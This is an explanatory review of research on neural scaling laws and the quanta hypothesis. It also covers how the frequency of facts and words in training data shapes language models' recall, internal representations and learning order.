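The loss curve was also steeper than predicted, with a step exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29, so training for ten times as many steps leaves 35% of the excess loss instead of 52%. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to rare subtasks being learned faster than predicted, but that seems to explain only part of the difference. If the n-th subtask takes n^(1.4 × 0.81) times as long as the first, the exponent should be 0.4/1.134, or about 0.35.

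The finite list of subtasks probably contributes to the rest. The derivation assumes infinitely many quanta, each rarer than the last, but this task has only 500, and the loss reaches zero once the network has learned them all. Going from 50 learned subtasks to 100 removes about 40% of the remaining loss on a list of 500, compared with 24% on an infinite list.

Varying α gave further discrepancies. The step exponent was consistently higher than predicted. The parameter exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. The data exponent was well above its prediction for small α, though the number of subtasks learned grew roughly as D^(1/(1+α)) when the experimenters continued training past the stopping point. They suspect that stopping early kept the network from learning some subtasks.

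In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) repeated the test with a related family of parity tasks. On 64 equally complex tasks, each depending on two positions, the rank correlation between frequency and acquisition time was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned the tasks exactly in order from most to least frequent. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single task.

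They also measured scaling exponents for three values of α. The parameter exponents came within 6% of α. The data exponents were off by 10% to 27%. Those figures come from only the middle stretch of each curve, because the curves began and ended with plateaus, and the fit was sensitive to where the stretch ended.

One version of the theory allows for unequal difficulty by making learning time proportional to κ/p, where κ measures how hard a quantum is to acquire given what the network already has. If the number of exposures needed changes with rank k as k^δ, the data exponent becomes α/(1+α+δ). With α = 0.4, making rare skills somewhat harder than common ones, say with δ = 0.5, would lower the exponent from 0.29 to 0.21. The model can therefore account for differences in difficulty if they follow a regular trend with rank, but δ must also be measured, and this can't be done by counting examples.

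### Looking for quanta in a language model

Testing the theory on natural text is much harder because the text doesn't come with a list of subtasks. Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of openly published language models trained on about 300 billion tokens of a text collection called The Pile. The models they used had from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from the model's internal representations. They recorded each model's loss on each of about 10 million test tokens.

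Average loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083 across the six smaller models. The fit excludes the largest model, which didn't follow the trend. If the parameter exponent equals α, the frequency of the kth most common quantum should fall as k^(−1.083). This distribution has a very long tail, and increasing the parameters tenfold removes only 17% of the excess loss.

The quantization model also predicts an exponent of 0.083/1.083, or 0.077, for training steps. On the Pythia training curves, Michaud and colleagues measured values between 0.037 and 0.06, so loss fell more slowly than predicted, whereas in the parity experiment it fell faster. A small model that runs out of capacity partway through training would show a flatter curve, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the language models' exponents for model size and training steps don't have the simple relationship that the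 theory suggests.

The losses on individual tokens also differ from those on the parity puzzles. If each token depended on one quantum, tokens should fall into two groups according to whether the model has learned that quantum. In the Pythia models, a loss near zero was by far the most common value, and larger models had more such tokens, but the remaining tokens did not form a second group. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

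Across the seven models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but more often it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues describe this with terms from genetics, where some inherited diseases depend on a single gene. They call a token monogenic if it depends on a single quantum, in which case its loss should drop once, and polygenic if it depends on several, in which case its loss should fall a little each time the model gains one of them. By this reading, most tokens in natural text are polygenic. The researchers caution that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

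To find the quanta themselves, they grouped tokens by their gradients. A token's gradient is the list of changes to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce the loss on that token. The idea is that if the model uses the same internal machinery to predict two tokens, then both gradients should involve the same parameters in similar ways. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Choose 10,000 tokens that the model predicts correctly with a probability above about 90%, leaving out those it could simply copy from earlier in the text.
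2. Calculate the gradient for each token and scale all the gradients to the same length.
3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients.
4. Apply a standard clustering algorithm, which puts tokens with similar gradients into the same group.

The calculation takes a lot of compute, so it was run only on the smallest Pythia model. Many, but not all, of the clusters made sense. One contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence, though the number to predict differed each time. Most clusters consisted of examples of the same token, but on inspection the examples usually also shared a reason for predicting it.

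If each cluster is a quantum, cluster sizes estimate the quanta's frequencies and should fall as rank to the power −1.08. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the measured exponent was about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they consider the result compatible with the theory, though they call the measurement very imprecise.

This test is weaker than the two figures make it look. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to α = 0.24, and at that value, ten times the parameters would remove 42% of the excess loss instead of 17%. An uncertainty of 0.2 in the slope allows any α between 0.04 and 0.44, which ranges from barely improving with scale to improving about as fast as predicted for the networks on the parity puzzles.

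They also tried the method on the parity data, where the true slope was −1.4, and got about −1.1. This error of about 0.3 is larger than the difference the method was supposed to resolve. If clustering also made the slope too shallow for language, the true slope there would be steeper than −1.24 and further from the prediction.

A slope near −1 could also have another explanation. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent close to 1, and most clusters contained a single repeated token. A method that sorted tokens mostly by which word they were would produce something close to the predicted slope even if the model's knowledge didn't come in quanta. And with 10,000 tokens spread over as many as 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has as few as ten tokens, which leaves little data at the rare end, where the theory's predictions are most distinctive.

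### Does learning come in steps?

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Large language models typically seem to improve gradually, and the researchers cite work suggesting that many reported jumps in ability are artefacts of the metric. For example, an all-or-nothing score for a long answer can leap from near zero to near one while the probability of each correct token rises steadily. They acknowledge that treating learning as a smooth process might be simpler than supposing that most tokens draw on many hidden steps.

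The reply that most tokens are polygenic is coherent, and Minniti and colleagues demonstrate the effect on tasks whose parts are known. They built 32 tasks that each combine two parities, one private to the task and one shared among tasks, so that the answer is 0 only when both are 1. A network that has learned only the private parity can answer with certainty when it is 0, which is half the time, and must guess otherwise, so its average loss should be half a bit. In the example they highlight, the loss fell to about half a bit, stayed there until the network learned the shared parity, and then dropped sharply. The steps are easy to see because each task has only two parts, but they would blur into a slope if there were fifty.

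Enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve, so a smooth curve alone is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. To test whether a smooth curve is made up of such steps, someone has to identify the parts independently and show that each is learned suddenly, wherever it is used.

Minniti and colleagues attempted this on a small transformer that learned from 300 examples to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. They measured how much the updates at each stage of training helped each prediction, and looked for sets of predictions that improved at the same times. Their method treats each prediction as either in a set or out of it, but allows a set to improve gradually. Of the 13 sets they found, three made nearly all their gains before the first checkpoint saved after the start of training, and the other ten made theirs in separate bursts between about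 250 and 1,500 steps. A simplified model built from these sets chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. When they divided the predictions more finely, into 22 sets, those learned later tended to be less frequent.

This is better evidence for discreteness than the shape of a loss curve, because the sets came from the training record rather than a designer's list. But naming numbers follows a short, regular procedure, which makes it close to the best case for finding separable parts. Minniti and colleagues say they haven't tested the approach on natural language, and that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many half-learned routines.

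Much of what the quantization model predicts doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose that every skill improves gradually, and that the excess loss on its examples follows some smooth curve f(p·t), which depends on frequency p and training time t only through their product. The total excess loss is then

L(t) − L_∞ = Σ p_k · f(p_k · t)

At time t, the skills being learned are those with p_k near 1/t. With power-law frequencies, their rank is near t^(1/(1+α)). Measuring ranks in multiples of t^(1/(1+α)) turns the sum into a constant times t^(−α/(1+α)), as long as f falls quickly enough. The exponent is the same as it would be if each quantum were learned all at once. Kunstner and colleagues' simplest case, in which a skill's error shrinks gradually, by a constant factor at each step, would also produce this exponent.

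A correct step exponent would therefore support the power law and the 1/p rule, but it wouldn't be evidence of discreteness. The claim that frequent skills come first would also still hold if learning is smooth, though acquisition time would then depend more heavily on the chosen threshold. But smooth learning would rule out the idea that a model's knowledge is a list that one could in principle write out, and the expectation that a specific ability will appear suddenly at a specific point. Even if learning is discrete, an ability should appear suddenly only when the task relies on one quantum, or on several that are close together on the list. A task whose quanta are spread widely along the list should improve gradually.

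Michaud and colleagues suggest that quanta might be better arranged in a hierarchy, where some depend on others, than in a single ordered list.

### Where the power law might come from

The third hypothesis is an assumption about the data that the original model doesn't explain. Zipf's law makes it plausible for words, but it is less obvious why the frequencies of grammar, arithmetic and geography skills should all follow a single power law.

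A hierarchy offers one possible explanation. Minniti and colleagues suppose that skills build on one another in levels. Near the bottom are a few routines that nearly every text calls for, such as recognising a noun phrase. Higher up are specialised ones, such as finding an off-by-one error in a loop of computer code. There are far more specialised skills than basic ones, and each is used far less often. If W(d) is the number of skills up to level d and p(d) is the typical frequency at that level, they assume that

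log p(d) ≈ −(1+α) · log W(d)

A skill at level d has rank k ≈ W(d), so its frequency is about k^(−(1+α)), the power law that the quantization model assumes.

If, for example, each level has ten times as many skills as the one below, and each of those skills is used about a twelfth as often, then 1+α is log 12/log 10, or 1.08, which is close to the value inferred from the Pythia models. Each level would account for about 17% less use in total than the level below it. Language models would then improve very slowly with size because the number of skills rises from level to level almost as fast as the use of each skill falls.

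The argument requires only that the two rates stay in proportion, whatever formula each follows, but it doesn't explain why they should. In the experiments that matched the predicted exponents, the program that generated the data imposed this proportionality. It is not known whether natural text has it too. Finding out would require a precise list of skills, which gradient clustering failed to produce.

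### Training on repeated data

Developers increasingly expect computing power to grow faster than the supply of new text, so that they will have to train language models on the same text many times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the quantization model to this practical problem, drawing on Michaud's 2026 essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*.

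The central assumption is that repeated passes over a text do not teach a model new rare skills. A skill that helps on one token in ten million has ten exposures in a collection of 100 million tokens. After 16 passes the model has met it 160 times but has still seen only ten different examples. If learning the skill takes 100 different examples, no number of passes will be enough. The exposure threshold τ then applies to U, the number of unique tokens, and the last quantum the model can learn is the one for which U·p_n = τ. Counting repeated exposures therefore overestimates what the model can learn.

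More passes can still help a great deal. Trained on 100 million unique tokens, Xu and colleagues' largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, had a validation loss (loss on text kept out of training) of 5.30 after one pass and 3.34 after 16 passes combined with strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters and so discourages memorisation. In the quantization model's terms, a single pass ends long before the network has learned all the skills for which the text has enough examples. Repetition lets the network learn the rest of those skills, but it doesn't increase the number that can be learned from the text.

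From this they obtain a formula for the best loss that a model with N parameters can reach on U unique tokens:

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

E is the floor, and A and B are constants fitted to the results. The bracket is roughly the inverse of the number of quanta learned, which a shortage of either parameters or text can limit. The more familiar formula, known as the Chinchilla law after a DeepMind language model, adds two separate terms instead:

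L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β

In the Chinchilla law, going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In the quantization model, the benefit depends on whether the model has room for more quanta. Suppose that 100 million tokens hold enough examples for 1,000 quanta, that 400 million hold enough for 3,400, and that the scarcer resource, model capacity or data, alone sets the limit. A model with room for 900 quanta then gains nothing from the extra text, while a model with room for 5,000 learns another 2,400.

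Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens, and tuned the number of passes and the weight decay for each combination. The benefit of extra text grew with model size, as the quantization model predicts. They also fitted a version called SoftQ, which adds a constant, ρ, that controls how sharply the limiting factor switches from parameters to text. The table gives each formula's root-mean-square error, in the same units as the loss.

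| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 combinations | 400-million-token results, predicted from the rest | Results from another research group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Quantization model | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quantization formula has roughly half the error of the Chinchilla law on results not used to fit it, and it has one fewer constant. An existing seven-constant formula designed for repeated data did little better than Chinchilla. This comparison is the quantization model's most useful success on natural text so far, although the experiments are small by current standards, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation.

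The fit's success mainly supports the idea that parameters and unique text limit the same quantity. The theory describes what happens when one of the two is unlimited, but it doesn't specify how to combine them, so Xu and colleagues chose a convenient smooth form. The fit doesn't show that the shared quantity is a number of discrete skills.

The fitted values of α are also hard to interpret as a property of language. When Xu and colleagues fitted the quantization formula to their own results, α was 0.14 and the estimated loss floor was 0.23. On the other group's results, α was 0.50 and the floor was 2.32, even though that group had also prepared the text for Xu and colleagues' training runs. Over a narrow range of sizes, a low floor with a slow decline looks much like a high floor with a fast one, so a formula can predict the loss accurately even when the fit barely constrains the distribution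 of skill frequencies.

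## Does a fact's frequency determine whether a trained model recalls it?

Models recall common facts far more reliably than rare ones, but no frequency threshold separates the facts they recall from those they don't. Researchers test this by counting the training documents that support a fact and then asking the trained model a question about it. Facts suit this method because they are easier to count than most skills, and a model's knowledge of them is easy to test.

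### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took factual questions from two standard datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" Entity-linking software took about three weeks on a 128-core machine to find the names in 2.1 terabytes of text.

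Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. So on average, a count of 1,000 matching documents may include only about 330 that state the fact.

The largest model tested was BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters. It answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in the count. This gradual rise doesn't rule out a threshold number of exposures for each fact, because errors in the counts and differences in difficulty would smooth out the jump in accuracy that a fixed threshold would otherwise produce. Accuracy also depended heavily on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four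 times as accurate as the smallest, which had 560 million parameters.

To check whether models simply know more about famous people and places, Kandpal and colleagues also counted documents that mention only the question's entity or only the answer's. Both counts correlated with accuracy over the full set of questions, but neither did among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. A subject's fame apparently doesn't help a model recall a fact that rarely appears in the training data.

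Questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder. Human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest related training documents, and so did the models when Kandpal and colleagues put the right paragraph in the prompt.

To test whether the documents cause the recall, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web text. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained a second model from scratch. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong.

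This is good evidence that the documents matter. But the experiment compares many documents with none, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose if it saw half as many. The deletions also removed about 30% of the training text, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. This made the second model slightly worse in general, but that probably explains little of the large drop in accuracy.

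### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in arithmetic. They asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on The Pile, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 36% of the products right. Accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the tenth of first numbers that appear most often in the training data than for the tenth that appear least often. On addition problems, the model got 88% right and the gap was 17 points.

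Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in The Pile. A model that had learned a general method of multiplication should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. This suggests that it had learned much of its arithmetic number by number. The gap between common and rare numbers nearly disappeared when the rule was simple enough. Converting decades to years only requires appending a zero, and with four examples GPT-J got 97% of these conversions right, with a gap of at most 3 points.

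Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easy to multiply, so part of the gap may reflect difficulty. Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably close the gap. When the task was to convert minutes to seconds, going from two examples to 16 raised accuracy from 26% to 58% but widened the gap from 63 to 83 percentage points.

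### Frequency and the model's internal representations

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. Given "Miles Davis plays the", the model has to get from the hidden state for "Miles Davis" to one that predicts "trumpet". This normally involves many complicated, non-linear steps. For some relations, though, a single formula approximates all of them:

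o ≈ W·s + b

Here s is the subject's hidden state in a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician. When one pair of W and b works for nearly all subjects, researchers say the model represents the relation linearly.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how well this formula works for 24 relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. The procedure, which they adapted from earlier work, goes as follows:

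1. Take eight examples of the relation and calculate how small changes in s would change o in each.
2. Average the results to get W and b, and rescale W to improve the fit.
3. Use the formula in reverse to work out what change to the hidden state for "Miles Davis" should make the model answer "guitar".
4. Make that change inside the model and see whether the answer switches.

The causality score is the share of successful switches. A simpler test would check whether the formula and the model give the same answer, but a poorly trained model that gives one answer to everything could pass it.

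In the OLMo models, a relation's causality score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times its subjects and objects appeared together in training. It correlated less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the average number of joint appearances passed about 1,000 in the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the OLMo model with 1 billion. These thresholds also held at earlier training checkpoints.

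The larger OLMo model trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so its threshold of 1,000 co-occurrences is a frequency of one per 2 billion tokens. GPT-J's threshold of 2,000 co-occurrences in the roughly 300 billion tokens of The Pile is one per 150 million. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 2 as counts and about 13 as frequencies. This suggests that the count matters more than the share of the data, although three models are too few to establish it.

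These thresholds apply to the average over a whole relation, and a model can recall facts that it doesn't represent linearly, so they aren't thresholds for recall. For example, stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the causality score for that relation was 44%. Yet the larger OLMo model named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples. Merullo and colleagues don't know how it does this.

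The researchers also tried to estimate from a model how often each answer, such as "The Beatles", appeared in its training text, which would be useful when a developer publishes a model but not its data. They trained a statistical program to make these estimates from the OLMo model's scores. On relations the program had not seen, about 70% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. When they applied it to GPT-J without further training, 65% of its estimates were that close, compared with 42% for a program that used only the model's confidence and accuracy.

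A program trained on GPT-J and applied to OLMo did worse. It scored 49%, while always guessing the average frequency would have scored 41%. Estimates of how often a subject and object appeared together were barely better than guessing the average. Individual estimates could also be far off. Princess Diana appeared 27,094 times in The Pile, but the program estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother.

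### Varied wording and lucky guesses

Frequent facts have other advantages, such as more varied wording, that could explain some of these results. A thousand documents about Dante's birthplace probably include biographies, travel guides and quizzes, so some are likely to resemble the test question. An obscure fact may appear ten times, always in the same sentence. Kandpal and colleagues' deletions reduced both the number of documents and their variety, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

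Merullo and colleagues suspect that wording has little effect, partly because the correlation with counts is so strong. But if facts that appear more often are also worded in more ways, the correlation would be strong whether the count or the variety helps the model. An injection experiment can separate the two by planting one invented fact in the training data in 100 identical sentences and a similar fact in 100 different sentences.

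A model can also guess the right answer from surface cues. In one set of questions about which continent a landmark is on, the answer was Antarctica 74% of the time. A model could score well without knowing any of the landmarks, and Merullo and colleagues left this relation out. A model may also answer "Paris" to a question about France because the two words often appear together, whatever the question asks. Elazar and colleagues interpret the influence of co-occurrence on models' answers as a sign of such shallow heuristics. Chan and colleagues found that models prefer familiar country names, which is another sign of them.

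Deleting every document that contains both names and retraining can rule out guesses based on a name alone, because the model could still make those guesses afterward. But the deletion also removes the association between the names, so it can't rule out guesses based on that association. To test for these, researchers can keep both names in the text but change the stated relation between them, or ask several different questions about the same pair. Invented facts help with both problems, since the model can't infer the answer from anything else in its training data.

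### Rare facts in larger and newer models

Most facts a model could learn appear rarely in text, so it matters how well larger models recall rare facts. In the Wikipedia text that Gottesman and colleagues used, about three-quarters of the entities with any hyperlinks had ten or fewer, and only 13,000 of the 7.3 million entities had more than 1,000.

In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service, which Smith co-founded, checked the references against library databases. The researchers then combined accuracy and relevance into a quality score from 0 to 1. They had no access to the training data, so they estimated each topic's frequency from the number of papers about it in OpenAlex, a public catalogue. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million papers, to school dropout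 prevention in rural areas, with 32.

In 37 of the 38 models, quality was higher for topics with more papers, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to 16 models of known size:

quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀ P + 0.46·log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for 60% of the variance. For the most common and the rarest topic, it gives these values:

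| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Larger models do better on both topics, but the gap between the two topics is about twice as wide at 405 billion parameters as at 8 billion. It should narrow only once the score on the common topic approaches its maximum. We can't use the formula to test whether frequency itself matters less in larger models, because S is assumed to have the same effect inside the brackets at every model size.

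DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention. But across all 24 topics, the rank correlation between its scores and the number of papers on each topic was only 0.02. Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, because nearly all the model's references were correct. If so, frequency may now matter mainly for very rare topics in a model of this size, but one low score is weak evidence for that.

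The number of papers on a topic is also an imperfect measure of frequency. A model asked about climate change can choose the ten most famous of more than a million papers, while for the rarest topic it has to name almost a third of the catalogue's papers on it. The gap in the table therefore probably overstates the effect of frequency on any one reference.

A comparison of individual papers avoids this problem. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. If highly cited papers appear more often in training data, then larger models recall rarer references. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the results, because the formula fitted about equally well when the researchers gave credit only for the exact title of a real paper. Frequency seems to influence the errors too. Eight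 of the nine political science references from the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 were the same well-known book with different publication years.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026), a study of copyright risk, also found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote much less accurate biographies of rarely mentioned people than of frequently mentioned ones.

It is less clear whether accuracy depends less on frequency in larger models. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured the correlation between accuracy and an entity's total mentions, controlling for how often the name used in the question appeared. In the OLMo 2 family, the correlation fell from 0.13 at 1 billion parameters to 0.06 at 32 billion. In the Pythia family, it rose from 0.11 at 410 million to 0.14 at 12 billion. All four correlations are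 small, and the OLMo 2 models also trained for different lengths of time, so neither trend is strong evidence about the effect of model size.

### Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to recall it for that question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

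To test storage, they gave the model the source text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on at least one of the two tasks. To test recall, they asked four questions without the source text, such as two about where Oasis played its first gig and two about which band played its first gig at that club. The model had to be right more than half the time on all four.

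The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without working through intermediate steps before answering, they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
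|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Facts both stored and recalled | 84% | 60% |

The last row is the product of the first two. If the model had stored the less popular facts as often as the popular ones, the 24-point difference would shrink by only about 3 points. Most of the difference comes from facts that the model has stored but doesn't recall.

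Small models store fewer facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters had not stored 85% of facts, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion. The gap in storage between popular and less popular facts was also much larger in the 4-billion-parameter model than in the strongest models. Popularity therefore seems to affect mainly storage in small models and mainly recall in large ones.

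This conclusion warrants some caution. The storage test is much more lenient than the recall test, since it requires only one success out of two, while recall requires four out of four. The source text may also help the model work out an answer it hasn't stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. And popularity predicts storage even in Gemini 3 Pro, which failed to store 5.5% of the less popular facts and 0.5% of the popular ones. Storage may be a bigger problem for facts too obscure for Wikipedia.

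Some facts are stored but hard to recall. When models trained to reason before answering did so, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had otherwise failed to recall, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for less popular facts and 11 for popular ones.

Whether a model recalls a fact can also depend on the name used in the question. Nishida and colleagues asked the same questions about people and things under different names. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but answered that Jack Back, another name for the same man, is an actor. In a preliminary test of this model, changing the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of question pairs. Abbreviations and alternative names caused more changes than differences in spelling. Some of the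 right answers may be guesses. For example, the model correctly answered that "Pepillo II" plays soccer, but answered baseball when the question used his full name.

The frequency of the name in the question and the entity's total mentions under all its names each helped predict accuracy when the other was held fixed. A model therefore seems to apply some but not all of what it learns about an entity under one name to its other names. Counting only one name would miss some useful exposures, and counting every name equally would overestimate how well the model can answer a question that uses a rare name.

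## Are frequent words and facts learned earlier in training?

Language models learn common words before rare ones, and frequency predicts the order very well. Facts seem to follow the same pattern, but the evidence is less direct. Most researchers who track facts during training measure how many the model recalls at each checkpoint, and few estimate when it learned each one.

### Common and rare words

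Chang and Bergen took their 611 words from a checklist on which parents record which words their child can say. They trained four models on 852 million tokens of books and Wikipedia articles. Two were transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, and two were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. At about 200 points in each run, they measured the model's average surprisal for each word over up to 512 appearances in held-out text. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each word's values to smooth out noise. The word's acquisition time was the step at which the curve passed halfway from chance to the word's best value.

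The logarithm of a word's frequency alone accounted for 91% to 94% of the variance in the logarithm of its acquisition time, depending on the model. The words that all four models learned early, such as "a", "and" and "with", were all among the most frequent 3%. The words they all learned late, such as "giraffe", "popsicle" and "zebra", were all among the least frequent 15%.

In children, unlike in language models, a word's frequency in the speech they hear accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the age at which half of them say it. They say "ball" and "moo" early and "if" late, although "if" is among the most frequent tenth of the words they hear. Chang and Bergen attribute the difference to children's experience of objects and people, which a model trained on text lacks. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports another difference,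 based on a small GPT-2 trained on 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children.

Chang and Bergen also tested sentence length, word length, concreteness and word class. Adding all of these to frequency raised the share of variance explained only to between 92% and 95%. Three of the four models learned words that appeared in longer sentences slightly later. The models still learned frequent words first when the researchers moved the threshold for counting a word as learned from halfway to anywhere between 10% and 90% of the way.

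Checkpoints show the order in which a model learned words more reliably than the finished model does. The lowest surprisal that a model reached for a word correlated at 0.88 to 0.92 with the word's acquisition time, but frequency influences both. When Chang and Bergen removed the effect of frequency, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.46.

### Individual tokens in context

An average over 512 sentences hides a lot of variation, since a model may learn to predict "York" after "New" long before it can predict "York" after "the train to". Chang and colleagues therefore followed a million individual tokens, each at one place in a held-out text, through five training runs. The surprisal of a single token can fall, rise and fall again, so they replaced the S-shaped curve with a more flexible one made of 25 connected pieces. They dated the learning of each token to the first point where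 its curve crossed the halfway threshold.

They then predicted each token's acquisition time from its frequency, and added other properties one at a time to see how much each improved the prediction. They did the same for the token's surprisal at the end of training and for forgetting, which they measured as the total rise in surprisal along the curve. The first row of the table gives the percentage of variance that frequency accounts for, and the next five rows give the percentage points each property adds.

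| Property | Acquisition time | Final surprisal | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the token | 76.3 | 26.8 | 8.3 |
| Probability of the token given the previous four | +0.1 | +32.5 | +14.9 |
| Length of the preceding text | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Frequency of the words in the preceding text | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| Variety of words that appear near the token | +0.0 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Part of speech | +1.4 | +0.9 | +2.8 |
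| All six | 78.1 | 61.2 | 27.2 |

Frequency is a much better predictor of when a model learns a token than of how well the model ends up knowing it or whether the model retains it. For those outcomes, the preceding four tokens matter more. Longer contexts and more varied surroundings were each associated with very slightly later learning.

Frequency accounts for less here than in the earlier study, as one would expect. A token has the same frequency in every sentence, so frequency can't explain why the model learns to predict it in one sentence before another. Individual curves are also noisier than averages. Even between two runs of the same model, the acquisition times of the same tokens correlated at 0.84.

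Tokens that were likely given the previous four were learned slightly later than unlikely tokens of equal frequency, which seems backwards. Chang and colleagues examined 122 examples that were among both the least likely 1% and the earliest-learned 1%, and found that 96% of them never improved on chance by more than 5%. The model had hardly learned these tokens. Their surprisal dipped a little at the start of training and then rose, so the curve passed halfway to its minimum very early.

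### What counts as learning a word

The same measure may also exaggerate how early models learn common words. A model first learns how common each word is, then which contexts it appears in. Chang and colleagues found that their models' predictions were closest to those based only on overall frequency at around step 1,000. After that, they most resembled the predictions of a model that uses one preceding token, then two, three, and four.

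In one of Chang and Bergen's LSTMs, the word "for" began at a chance surprisal of 14.9 bits and eventually reached 4.4, so its threshold, halfway between the two, was about 9.7 bits. A model that ignores context and gives every word its overall frequency has a surprisal of 6.6 bits on a word that makes up 1% of the text, so it would pass this threshold without learning how the word is used. At the same threshold, this is true of any word more common than about one in 800. For a rare word such as "lollipop", learning the overall frequency makes predictions worse than chance, because the model then gives the word a very low probability everywhere.

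The measure itself therefore produces part of the frequency effect, but probably not all of it. With a threshold 90% of the way to the best value, "for" would have to reach about 5.5 bits, which a model could not achieve from the word's frequency alone. Frequent words still reached that threshold first.

Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, criticise the measure for a related reason. It tests a word only where it occurs, so a model that predicted "for" everywhere would score well on that word. They propose measures that also cover places where the word doesn't belong, and others that compare the model's predictions with those of a larger model. They tried nine measures on small models trained on text that resembled, to varying degrees, what children hear. Many still followed frequency closely, but others were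 harder to predict, and some never stabilised enough to give an acquisition time.

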